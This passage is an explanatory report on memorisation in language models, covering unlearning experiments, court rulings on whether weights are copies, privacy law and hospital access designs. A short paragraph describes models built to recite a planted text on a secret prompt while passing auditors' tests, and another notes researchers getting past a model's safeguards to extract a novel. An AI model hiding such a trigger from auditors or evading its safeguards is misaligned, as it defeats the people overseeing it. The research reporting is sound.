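The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without having seen the passages. For the rest, the researchers copied parts of the first model's internal calculations into the control while it processed the same prompt. This often made the control produce the next memorised token, and sometimes the next two, but almost never four in a row. In most of the layers they tested, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control used its own weights for part of the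 calculation.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the result with the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, in which the Dursleys are proud to say "that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on information from the opening of the sentence, but the "you" that follows does not, because any competent language model would predict it after "thank". They conclude that models store only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest using their general command of language, so it will be very difficult to remove the passage without damaging that ability.

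A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight in several Pythia models had contributed to memorising a sample of passages. They then set the most important weights to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, changing no more than one weight in 50,000 stopped it from completing any of the sampled passages exactly. Its loss on other passages rose by less than 0.1, so the average token became at most about 10 per cent less probable. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, it also worked to disable a single attention head, one of the many small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

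The two results are compatible, because a part of the network can be necessary for reciting a passage without storing its words. Eichin and colleagues also used a weak test of removal, counting a passage as removed if the model got even one of 32 tokens wrong. They sampled only 64 memorised passages per model, and they say that the effects on the model's other predictions remain unclear. They did not report whether the model could recite the passages again after further training or rounding.

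Other researchers have linked memorisation to weights in different places. Dentan and colleagues describe one study that linked it to an attention head in the lower layers, near the input, and another that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. This is what we would expect if reciting a passage takes several steps and interrupting any of them stops it.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, offer a middle position. They split some of the weights in OLMo 2 7B into components and ranked them by how much they mattered, on average, across a large sample of text. Components used for only a few texts rank low. After they removed the low-ranking components from three layers, the share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For memorised historical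 quotations, which they had not selected for removal, the share fell to 16.1 per cent.

The edited model kept nearly all its ability in logical reasoning and in answering questions about a supplied text. But it kept only 74 to 86 per cent of its original accuracy on factual questions asked without a source text, and accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. On mathematics it kept 66 to 74 per cent. In one problem it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues found something like a region for memorised text, but the model also used that region for arithmetic and obscure facts.

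### Text that only seems forgotten

A model may stop producing a passage during ordinary training, without anyone trying to remove it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked passages that seemed to occur only once in the data through the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, another open model. Some passages were absent from a model's output at one point in training but appeared later, nearly word for word, even though the model had apparently not been trained on them again in between.

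To test whether those passages had been in the weights all along, the researchers made 200 copies of the earlier version of Pythia, each with a small amount of random noise added to every weight. For each passage, they kept the output closest to it. Many of the missing passages came back. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), the noise was about as large as the changes that ordinary training makes to the weights.

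Random noise contains no information about the passages. Choosing the best of 200 outputs adds some, because the researchers knew what they were looking for, but only log₂(200) bits, which is less than 8. At roughly 4 bits per token, that would account for about two tokens of a 64-token passage. The controls also support the conclusion that the recovered text came from the weights. Noise didn't bring out passages that the model had seen but never memorised, or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness also failed to recover the missing text.

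The claim that the model saw these passages only once is less secure. Duan and colleagues counted a repeat only if at least 30 tokens in a row matched. Their examples include an automatic notice from an Ubuntu chat room and a website disclaimer, and both probably occur in many slightly different versions. When Huang and colleagues examined passages that a larger Pythia model seemed to have memorised after very few appearances, they found only templates, close variants and predictable patterns. They also showed a 6.9-billion-parameter model new passages once each, and it could reproduce at most about 12 tokens.

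The noise experiment still shows that a passage can remain in the weights when a model no longer produces it. Duan and colleagues found that the model's loss was much lower on the hidden passages than on passages it had not memorised, even when it failed to reproduce them. A developer checking whether unlearning has worked should therefore look at the probability of the passage as well as the output.

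That check is reliable only if the developer is honest. Che and colleagues built models that reproduced a planted text word for word in response to one special prompt but passed the standard loss-based tests. To do this deliberately, someone would have to control the training and, in one version, also the software that runs the model. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can't rule out this kind of concealment by measuring the loss on the text.

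## Is a model a copy of the works it has memorised?

Copyright law gives the copyright owner of a novel, song or photograph control over copying it. An AI developer might copy a work when it collects training data, when training encodes the work in the weights, and when the finished model outputs it. AI companies face more than a hundred pending infringement lawsuits, according to Lemley and Cooper. Most challenge training on copyrighted works, and a growing number concern outputs. Courts paid little attention to the weights themselves until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart.

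Whether the weights contain a copy matters because people copy and share weights files. Suppose a company downloads Llama 3.1 70B to its own server to help staff draft letters. If the weights legally contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, then on Lemley and Cooper's analysis Meta copied the novel by creating the model, and the company copied it again by downloading the file. That would be true even if nobody ever prompted the model for any of the novel's text. If the weights hold only information from which the model can assemble the text when prompted, the output may infringe copyright but the file probably doesn't.

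Even if weights are a copy, they may be legal. In the United States, a developer can argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. The exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out.

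### Munich and the song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their parameters and could reproduce them almost identically. OpenAI answered that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

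The Munich court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes two steps in the court's reasoning. First, the court found as a matter of fact that the models contained the lyrics, because the lyrics in the outputs were too long and complex, and matched the originals too closely, to be a coincidence. Second, it reasoned that German copyright law applies to any storage technology, and that courts had already treated compressed files and thumbnails as reproductions. To count as a reproduction, it was enough that someone with suitable tools could make the work, or a protected part of it, perceptible again "with some probability".

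That phrase alone would cover far too much. A model that samples from its full list of tokens gives nearly every passage some probability, including passages from novels published after its training ended. The court's test therefore depends on the first step, which serves the same purpose as a matched comparison. Length is a sensible factor, since Cooper and colleagues got far fewer false positives with 50-token suffixes than with 10-token ones. But length, complexity and overlap do not yield a false-positive rate, so a judge would have little guidance in a harder case, such as a single famous line.

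The text and data mining exception did not help OpenAI. The court accepted that it covers copies made while assembling the training data. But CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the exception assumes this copying does not affect the owner's commercial interests. Here, training had put the lyrics themselves into the parameters. The court also refused to treat the songwriters as having consented, because they did not have to expect memorisation as a normal use of their work.

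Commentators disagreed about how much training the exception still covered. Meese, in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), reports that the exception did not apply to training the model itself. Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), reads the judgment as allowing training under the exception as long as the model does not memorise the works. The same chamber returned to the point eight months later.

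### Munich and the six melodies

On 31 July 2026 the court decided GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose program turns short text prompts into songs. Conventus Law describes the judgment in detail. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", and this time its claim covered the music but not the lyrics. Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, which it took from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction. It kept the model on servers in Germany, so German law applied to any copy in the weights.

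GEMA prompted Suno's program with a song's title, its lyrics and a style label. It specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only six songs, and that models tend to retain works that occur often in their training data. The court was right that a limit on how much the parameters can hold in total is very weak evidence against their holding a few hit songs.

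Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the results by supplying full lyrics. The court accepted that lyrics affect the music, since a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but reasoned that a composer could still set the same words to an entirely different tune. It concluded that if the output had the original melody, that melody must have come from the model. The court also considered that repeating a prompt did not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stayed the same each time.

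Repeated attempts do give the experimenter some influence, because someone has to pick out the one that matched. But picking one output from 176 adds only log₂(176) bits of information, or less than 8. If four next notes are equally likely at each point in a tune, each note takes 2 bits to specify, so the selection could account for about four notes. It could account for somewhat more in practice, because the court required a recognisable melody, not an exact one, but selection is still a poor explanation for a whole chorus.

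A control would have made the finding stronger. GEMA could have given the program the titles and lyrics of songs released after its training ended, and counted how often it produced the real tunes. The court thought one matching output per song was enough and refused to appoint an expert, because Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation. A developer that offered a convincing alternative explanation might do better on similar facts.

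The court applied a looser legal test in Suno's case than in the OpenAI case, where it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". It held that a model memorises a work if its parameters take over at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns a model normally learns. Because audio models discard detail by design, the court did not require an exact copy and considered what the model had taken rather than how much. It compared the weights to a JPEG, in which the information is scattered, and to an MP3, which keeps only what people can hear.

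Suno's most technical objection was that a reproduction needs a stable storage state with an address, from which someone can retrieve the work repeatedly and regardless of context. The court found this condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters. The research supports that finding only in part, because a person who controls the weights and the decoding rule can get the same output repeatedly, but nobody can yet point to where a song is stored. The court also held that the right of reproduction does not require repeatable playback at all, and this answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can locate the song.

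The court found that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement, which is complete once users have access, whether or not anyone retrieves a song. GEMA also relied on a narrower right covering works that people can get at a time of their choosing. That claim failed because a user who may need 176 attempts can't choose when the song will appear. Conventus Law points out that the finding of direct infringement also depended on the songs coming out in response to open-ended prompts. If a model reproduced works only when prompts pushed it towards them, a court would have to assess its provider's liability differently.

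On text and data mining, the chamber agreed with Open Future in principle but made the proviso much stricter. It held that the exception can cover the training of generative AI, but not works that end up in the parameters. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, training on protected works falls outside the exception entirely. Read literally, that could exclude most ordinary training of large models in Germany, because neither deduplication nor differential privacy reliably keeps a widely copied work out of the weights.

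### London and Getty's photographs

Getty Images accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures without consent to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London ruled on 4 November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's works. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the central finding that, by the end of training, "the model does not store any of those works". The court also found that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy".

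The law firm Taylor Wessing interprets the judgment as distinguishing learned parameters from stored reproductions. On this reading, a claimant who alleges memorisation has to prove that the model contained a copy at some point. Showing that the photographs influenced the weights would not be enough.

The finding would be wrong if it covered every picture Stable Diffusion was trained on, because researchers have extracted some of its training images. If it covers only Getty's photographs, it is compatible with that result. The extracted images would help Getty only if some of them were Getty's own. To bring a case like GEMA's, Getty would have to name particular photographs and show that the model produces them from prompts that don't describe them in detail.

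### Do the rulings conflict?

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | London, 4 November 2025 | Munich, 11 November 2025 | Munich, 31 July 2026 |
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Music of six songs |
| Finding about the weights | They do not store the photographs | They contain the lyrics | They contain at least part of the music |
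| Evidence for memorisation | None that the court accepted as proof of a stored copy | Long, closely matching outputs | Recognisable tunes, after 4 to 176 attempts |
| Legal test | Has the model ever contained a copy? | Can the work be made perceptible again with some probability? | Have the parameters taken over part of the content itself? |
| Are the weights a copy? | No | Yes | Yes |

The courts disagreed less than the last row suggests, since all three judgments required more than influence on the weights for a model to count as a copy. American judges took the same view in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). They dismissed claims that training a model on the claimants' works was enough to make it a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one.

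The judges also started from different findings of fact. The Munich court concluded from specific outputs that the weights contained specific songs, while the London court found that the weights in its case contained no photographs. A judge could accept both findings under a single rule, that a model is a copy of only the works it has memorised. Popular lyrics are the kind of text that models memorise most readily, because many websites carry the same words.

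A disagreement remains about what it means to store a work. The Munich court treats information scattered across billions of parameters as storage if a recognisable version can come out. The London judgment refers to a model that "stores" or "contains" a copy, which could cover scattered information or require something closer to an ordinary file. If Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs, the London court would have had to choose between these readings. Differences in evidence explain the different results so far, but courts may reach different results in future cases even when the evidence is similar.

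All three decisions come from courts of first instance, so higher courts could change them. Hannes Snellman, a Nordic law firm, expected OpenAI to appeal against the first Munich ruling. The Suno judgment was not final when delivered, and Suno could appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal. Conventus Law expected an appeal to focus on the standard for memorisation, the 176 prompts and the court's decision to rule on training in the United States.

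### Objections to the Munich approach

According to Jakub Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the Munich court's OpenAI ruling made the mere possibility of reconstructing a work enough for infringement, even with no physical copy inside the model. He argues that this confuses the possibility of making a copy with an actual copy, stretches "reproduction" far beyond its purpose, and undermines the exception for text and data mining.

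The court first ruled out coincidence, so it did not count every text that a model could output. The objection would be decisive if it had. Wyczik's worry is more persuasive after the Suno judgment, in which part of a work's content was enough and a matching output could take 176 attempts. The court did not say in either ruling how improbable an output must be before the work no longer counts as stored. At one in 176, a patient user will get the song in an afternoon. But by the matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has clearly memorised passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that nobody could extract in a lifetime, and the Munich test gives no clear answer on whether those passages are stored.

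Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises lawyers for talking about training as a single act. Developers first make ordinary copies of texts on disks and in memory. During training, the computer makes short-lived copies and overwrites them. Afterwards the developer can delete the texts, leaving only a huge table of weights. Separating these stages is useful, and the Munich court did so when it allowed copies in the training data but not in the model. Nobody can read the lyrics in that case by looking at the weights, but this doesn't show that the model contains no copy. An MP3 file contains a copy of a song even though nobody can hear it by looking at the bytes.

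Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, examines the more basic question of whether the law should call such an encoding a reproduction at all, given that it is probabilistic and no one can perceive it directly. The wording of the EU's 2001 copyright directive favours the Munich court's view, since it covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". But its drafters can hardly have had neural networks in mind, and the broad wording doesn't specify when a form of storage is too indirect to count.

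Others would stop using the concept of memorisation in copyright law. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* contrasts Cooper and Grimmelmann with the legal scholar Larroyed, who challenged the concept's use altogether in 2025. Haviv and colleagues, who made the earlier comparison with a deleted file, also want to separate memorisation from copyright. Authors could then sue only over the training data and the outputs. An author might have no claim against someone who copies a weights file but never uses it to produce her book, even if the model has memorised the whole text.

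### How easily must the work come out?

No American court has yet decided whether weights can be a copy of a memorised work. *Kadrey v. Meta* came close to the subject, but according to Taylor Wessing, the court asked whether Llama reproduces the claimants' books because this bears on market harm, which is part of the fair use analysis. Lemley and Cooper later failed to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, so it would have made a poor test case for the theory that the weights are a copy.

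American law defines a copy as something fixed in a tangible medium, such as paper or a disk. As Lemley and Cooper summarise the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report, weights are fixed in this way, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. They note that the Office cited no case in support. The argument also assumes the difficult part, that weights "contain" a work whose text appears only when someone runs the model.

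Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy, in copyright's sense, of any work it has memorised, and that the copying happens during training. They define a piece of training data as memorised when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model, by any method and whether or not the user wanted the text. A later output can show that the model has memorised a work, but it does not cause the memorisation. How often such outputs reach users depends on the design of the whole system, including its filters.

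Lemley and Cooper predict that courts applying existing American law will use a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs". They call existing law largely unhelpful on the question, consider the predicted result unsatisfying as policy, and suggest changing the law.

The two papers share an author, Cooper, and their positions agree on the clearest cases. Under both, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, but the evidence so far gives no reason to call it a copy of *Sandman Slim*. Small changes of wording would not help the developer under either position, because copyright infringement does not require an identical copy. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, which can cover much looser matches than the five-edit limit researchers have used for near-verbatim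 text.

The two tests may give different answers for *The Da Vinci Code*. Researchers could extract only part of the novel, even allowing 100,000 attempts per passage. If that part is a substantial portion, it meets Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, but it would be odd to call the process straightforward. Suno's six songs fall between the two books, because a match took far fewer attempts but an ordinary user might still have given up.

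Under a test based on ease of extraction, a model file could also become a copy when someone publishes a better extraction method, even though the weights had not changed. A company that lawfully downloaded the weights one year might find the next year that it was holding an infringing copy. A court could avoid this by fixing the date or the methods that count, but its ruling would then depend on the state of research as much as on the model.

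Product safeguards raise a similar problem. Researchers extracted most of *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet only after they got past its safeguards. A good filter could keep the weights from counting as a copy if extraction has to be straightforward for an ordinary user, but the filter is irrelevant if the test applies to the weights alone. Testing the weights alone fits the legal question better, because a person who copies the weights file doesn't necessarily copy the filter.

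### The first case at the EU's highest court

A ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for Germany and the other member states. The court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian website's article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and the summary included a 25-metre pool that the article had not mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The website's owner sued under a special EU right for press publishers and did not claim copyright in the article.

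The facts of the Hungarian case are poorly suited to deciding whether weights are a copy, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers. Even a word-for-word summary might have come from the website rather than the weights. The court nevertheless asked about training as well as the chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union to declare the two questions on training inadmissible, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges are free to reject his advice. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the website's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He added for completeness that the exception for text and data mining generally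 permits training on protected works. That doesn't contradict the Munich court, which also accepts training in principle but objects to memorisation.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has a separate passage on "the trained model in itself", within the part on training. The passage will not bind anyone. Szpunar also warns that on the hypothetical questions he will sometimes give only a provisional view, which he may refine in later cases. The press release does not mention whether a trained model is a copy.

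If the judges follow his opinion on admissibility, they will decide when a chatbot's answer infringes a publisher's right and leave the question about the weights for another case. More than a year earlier, Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the court would probably be able to "bracket this tricky question". A German appeal over memorised songs would be harder to decide without answering it.

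## Should weights be guarded as strictly as their training data?

A hospital that has trained a model on its patients' letters has to decide who may use the model and who may have a copy of the weights. Limiting both to the people who may read the letters is cautious, but it keeps a useful tool from other people for little reason if the model has kept almost nothing of any one letter. Privacy regulators disagree about how much a model has to retain before the law treats it like the records, and security officials face a similar question about classified documents.

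### Does privacy law cover the weights?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. If a weights file is personal data, even a company that only stores it needs a legal basis, must keep it secure, and must answer requests from the people it relates to.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), concluded that language models store no personal data. His main argument was that models process text as tokens, which don't identify anyone. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") is split into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "ller" more likely than "he" after "Mü", which he regarded as a fact about German, not about Ms Müller. He contrasted such tokens with a vehicle identification number, which is meant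 to identify one car and, through it, the owner. Denmark's data protection authority had already compared a model to a statistical report.

The argument holds for a single pair of tokens but not for a long passage. No single character in a text file is about anyone, but the file contains information about Mia Müller because its characters are in a particular order. If a model gives a very high probability to a fifty-token passage from her medical letter, and a model that never saw the letter doesn't, the first model's weights also contain information about her.

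His second argument was that extraction takes too much effort to count as a way of identifying someone. EU courts ignore methods that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, money or labour, and he thought that attacks on models might meet both criteria. He pointed out that the $200 Nasr's group spent on ChatGPT did not include their expertise or the work of checking outputs against nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about a stranger collecting random training data, but a patient's former husband who knows her date of birth and street could check an output about her without that text.

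The Commissioner seems to have changed his mind at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025, in a case about Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports that two people who attended, one of them on the plaintiff's side, said he abandoned his earlier view there. The official minutes record that he made a statement but not what he said. The court let Meta go ahead the next day, but the case was about the training, so the ruling is little help in deciding the status of the finished weights.

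### A test based on the likelihood of extraction

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected any general answer in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) and told authorities to judge each model separately. Some models are never anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, the EDPB accepts that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information can still relate to someone when it is written as numbers.

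A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from its weights is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone getting it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB applies this standard to every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough. If a model has memorised 0.01 per cent of a million patients' records, a hundred patients can still object. The EDPB also requires authorities to consider direct access to the model, so an output filter alone can't show that the model meets the standard. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can access than of one that anyone can download. If a model passes a set of attack tests, that is evidence only that it resists those particular attacks.

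The Hamburg Commissioner and the EDPB also give different advice to companies that use someone else's model. The Commissioner held that a developer's unlawful training does not affect whether a customer may use the model. The EDPB agrees if the model is anonymous, but if it retains personal data, the customer should have taken reasonable steps to check that the developer did not obtain the data unlawfully.

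In July 2026 the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public comment, added the idea that anonymity depends on who holds the data, following a ruling by the EU's highest court. A file might be personal data for a hospital that can recognise its patients, but anonymous for a laboratory that can't. If the laboratory is reasonably likely to pass the file to someone who can identify the patients, though, it is personal data for the laboratory too. The people to consider may include rogue employees and criminals, and a contract that forbids identification is not enough by itself.

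The other idea is to compare models trained with and without one person's records. Suppose someone can use a model to work out that John Smith probably has diabetes. The developer trains a second model without his records and tries the same inference. If the second model supports the conclusion equally well, the conclusion came from general patterns, such as how age and weight relate to diabetes, and the first model reveals nothing that depends on his records. If only the first model supports it, the information came from his records. Membership inference researchers use the same reasoning when they train reference models. This test distinguishes learning about medicine from leaking a patient's file better than any argument about tokens.

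Under the draft, the attacker's uncertainty also matters to some extent. In one example, a method correctly infers a single employee's salary from a company's data, but the EDPB does not count this as a successful attack because nobody can tell which of the method's answers is correct. A model that outputs made-up diagnoses for most patients may protect real patients in a similar way. A patient loses that protection if the true diagnosis stands out, for instance because the model returns it on every run with a very high probability.

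New legislation may not change the question much. In October 2026 the EU's governments agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position would also state in the GDPR that developers can train on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The European Parliament will probably not settle its own position before February 2027.

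### What can a person have erased?

The Hamburg Commissioner holds that a person can ask a company to erase a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but can't make requests about the weights because they hold nothing about her. The EDPB holds that the right to erasure applies to a model that isn't anonymous, just as it applies to a database. Erasing one person's data from a model is much harder, though, because nobody can look up her entry.

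France's data protection authority, CNIL, has published the most practical advice. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) prefers retraining without the person's data, and accepts output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase him. The model draws on many public sources and correctly tells users what positions certain public figures hold. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be extremely expensive.
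- A man finds that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim. The company must in principle offer him a solution.

A developer can collect several requests and handle them in one scheduled retraining. It normally has a month to respond, or three if the work is complex. If the next training run is later than that, CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs. The developer should also encourage anyone who has an older version of the model to delete or replace it.

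The developer may not know whether the model has memorised anything about the person who complains. CNIL suggests asking her for prompts that produce her data, or searching the training data for her and then testing the model on what is found. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her so. CNIL prefers a filter that blocks personal details in general to a list of people who have asked to be forgotten. Filtering by list could help an outsider work out who is on it, because the model's answers change for listed names.

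In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and it expects them to rely largely on filters for now. When a model outputs sensitive details that the developer collected by accident, the EDPB says the developer should block them immediately and consider unlearning later, if the technique becomes reliable. The EDPB bases its approach to accidental collection on a ruling about search engines. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), Privacy World's critique of the draft, objects that a model cannot remove one individual as a search engine can.

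The comparison is better than that objection suggests, because a search engine that removes a link also leaves the page online. But the page is on somebody else's site, whereas the memorised text is in the developer's own file, and anyone who gets a copy of that file also gets the text, even if they don't get the filter.

### Inherited restrictions

Under American rules on classified information, which long predate language models, a report that draws on several sources takes the highest classification of any of them. For example, a summary of nine unclassified cables and one secret cable is secret unless a reviewer establishes that it contains nothing secret. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries similarly advised that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.

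Applying the rule to weights causes two problems. First, a reviewer can read a summary and cross out the secret sentence, but nobody can read a weights file that way, so any decision to lower the file's classification has to rest on tests of what the model reveals.

The second problem is that many organisations control access document by document, not by level. In a hospital, a cardiologist may be allowed to read letters about her own patients but not about other cardiologists' patients. A model trained on all the letters has no such divisions, because every user queries the same weights. Software can check who is asking, but it can't remove one letter's effect on the model for one user. It also can't reliably trace an answer to a particular letter, since the model may combine wording from many similar documents.

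If a model inherits every restriction on its training data, only someone allowed to read all the letters it was trained on may use it. In a large hospital, that could be nobody. This strict rule treats any influence on the weights as a copy. A model trained on trillions of tokens would have to be kept as secret as a single letter among them, even if nobody could ever recover that letter. The rule is still a sensible starting point, because it leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to share the model more widely.

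### Designs that keep permissions

Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the restricted documents out of the shared weights.

The usual method is retrieval. When a doctor asks about a patient, the software first checks which documents that doctor may read, then searches only those and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model's weights don't change. Erasure is simple too, and the CNIL notes that people can exercise their rights over a connected database in the ordinary way. The check has to come before the search because once a document's text is in the prompt, a clever question may get it out, even if the model has been instructed not to mention it. Retrieval also can't correct bad permissions. If someone once gave the whole hospital access to a folder of psychiatric reports, the chatbot will make them much easier to find.

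Another method is to train a separate component for each group of users. Each hospital department could have its own adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, and the software would load only the adapters for the departments where the user works. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and university researchers released in 2025, uses larger components called experts. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. The experts can then run together in one model, though none was trained on another owner's data. An owner can later withdraw its expert, which also removes whatever the expert learned.

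The main purpose of FlexOlmo is to let organisations contribute data without handing it over. To use the design for access control, a developer would have to limit the available experts to those the user has permission to use, before the model chooses among them. Separate components also don't separate access within a group. Every cardiologist who loads the cardiology adapter can draw on the letters of every cardiology patient, and an adapter for each patient would defeat the purpose of training.

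| Design | Who can draw on a letter | How to erase the letter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval under the user's permissions | People who may read it | Delete it from the database | Passes on any mistakes in the permissions |
| One adapter or expert per group | Everyone in the group | Retrain or discard that component | No separation within the group |
| One shared model, withheld from most staff | Everyone who may query the model | Retrain the model | Few people can use it |

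Retrieval is the best choice when users need facts from particular documents. Training on restricted data makes more sense when they need a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital.

### Checks before a model leaves

In Britain, researchers often study health records inside a secure computer system that lets nothing out until staff have checked it. The staff know how to check a table, for example by looking for cells that describe only two or three people, but that experience doesn't help them check a file of weights.

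GRAIMATTER, a British research project, produced recommendations for this situation in 2022. It recommended that researchers say at the start if they hope to take a trained model out, and that staff test the model with simulated attacks before deciding. The training method also matters, because some older kinds of model keep whole records by design. The support vector machine, for example, sorts new cases by comparing them with selected training examples, and the CNIL names it as a model whose parameters can explicitly contain training data. A follow-up project, SACRO, built software that runs some of the checks and leaves the decision to a person. These tools work better for models that sort or score patients than for language models, which can output sentences. In France, the CNIL, the national cybersecurity agency and other public bodies are building a shared library of privacy tests through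 a joint project called PANAME.

People can still object to a model that is kept inside a secure system. Researchers in London trained Foresight, a model that predicts medical events, inside NHS England's secure system on records of about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. In 2025 organisations representing family doctors objected that the doctors had supplied data for covid-19 research and did not know about this use, and NHS England paused the project that June. An extraction test could not have resolved the objection, because it was about permission to train the model.

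Armed forces have so far relied more on prompts than on training. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data in secure data centres. Commercial models already answered questions in classified settings, but putting a document in a prompt need not change the weights. A secure data centre keeps outsiders away, but a model trained there on a secret report could still reveal an agent's name to anyone with access to the model, including people who are cleared for that level but have no need to know the name.

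### A hospital with 50,000 letters

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 letters to help doctors draft new ones. The letters average 400 tokens, and training goes through them five times.

The model's size doesn't rule out that its weights contain every letter. At about 4 bits per token, the letters take 80 million bits in total. If the capacity measured in small models, 3.6 bits per parameter, applies here, the weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 360 times as much. Training only a small adapter would protect the letters less than it seems. With a million parameters at 3 bits each, the adapter couldn't hold all the letters, but it could hold the full text of about 1,900.

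Earlier experiments give a very rough idea of how much the model might memorise. The letters contain about 150,000 sequences of 128 tokens. In a single pass, Borkar and colleagues' model memorised 0.015 per cent of sequences of that length from web pages and 4.6 per cent from company emails. At those rates, the hospital's model would memorise between 22 and 6,900 sequences, and five passes would probably raise the number. Many would be standard phrases, such as the line at the foot of every appointment notice, but the hospital would have to check the sequences to know that.

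The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical reports after replacing the patients' names. Simple queries extract personal data, but only from the public text used in the original training. The CNIL says the hospital can either stop testing and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or try stronger attacks to find out. The answer affects how much protection the model needs, because leaking a diagnosis is much more serious than leaking a public web page.

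Our hospital should begin by treating the weights as confidentially as the letters and giving only a small test team access. Before training, it also needs to set aside every letter about some randomly chosen patients, to provide a fair comparison later. The selection should be by patient because two letters about the same woman share many details.

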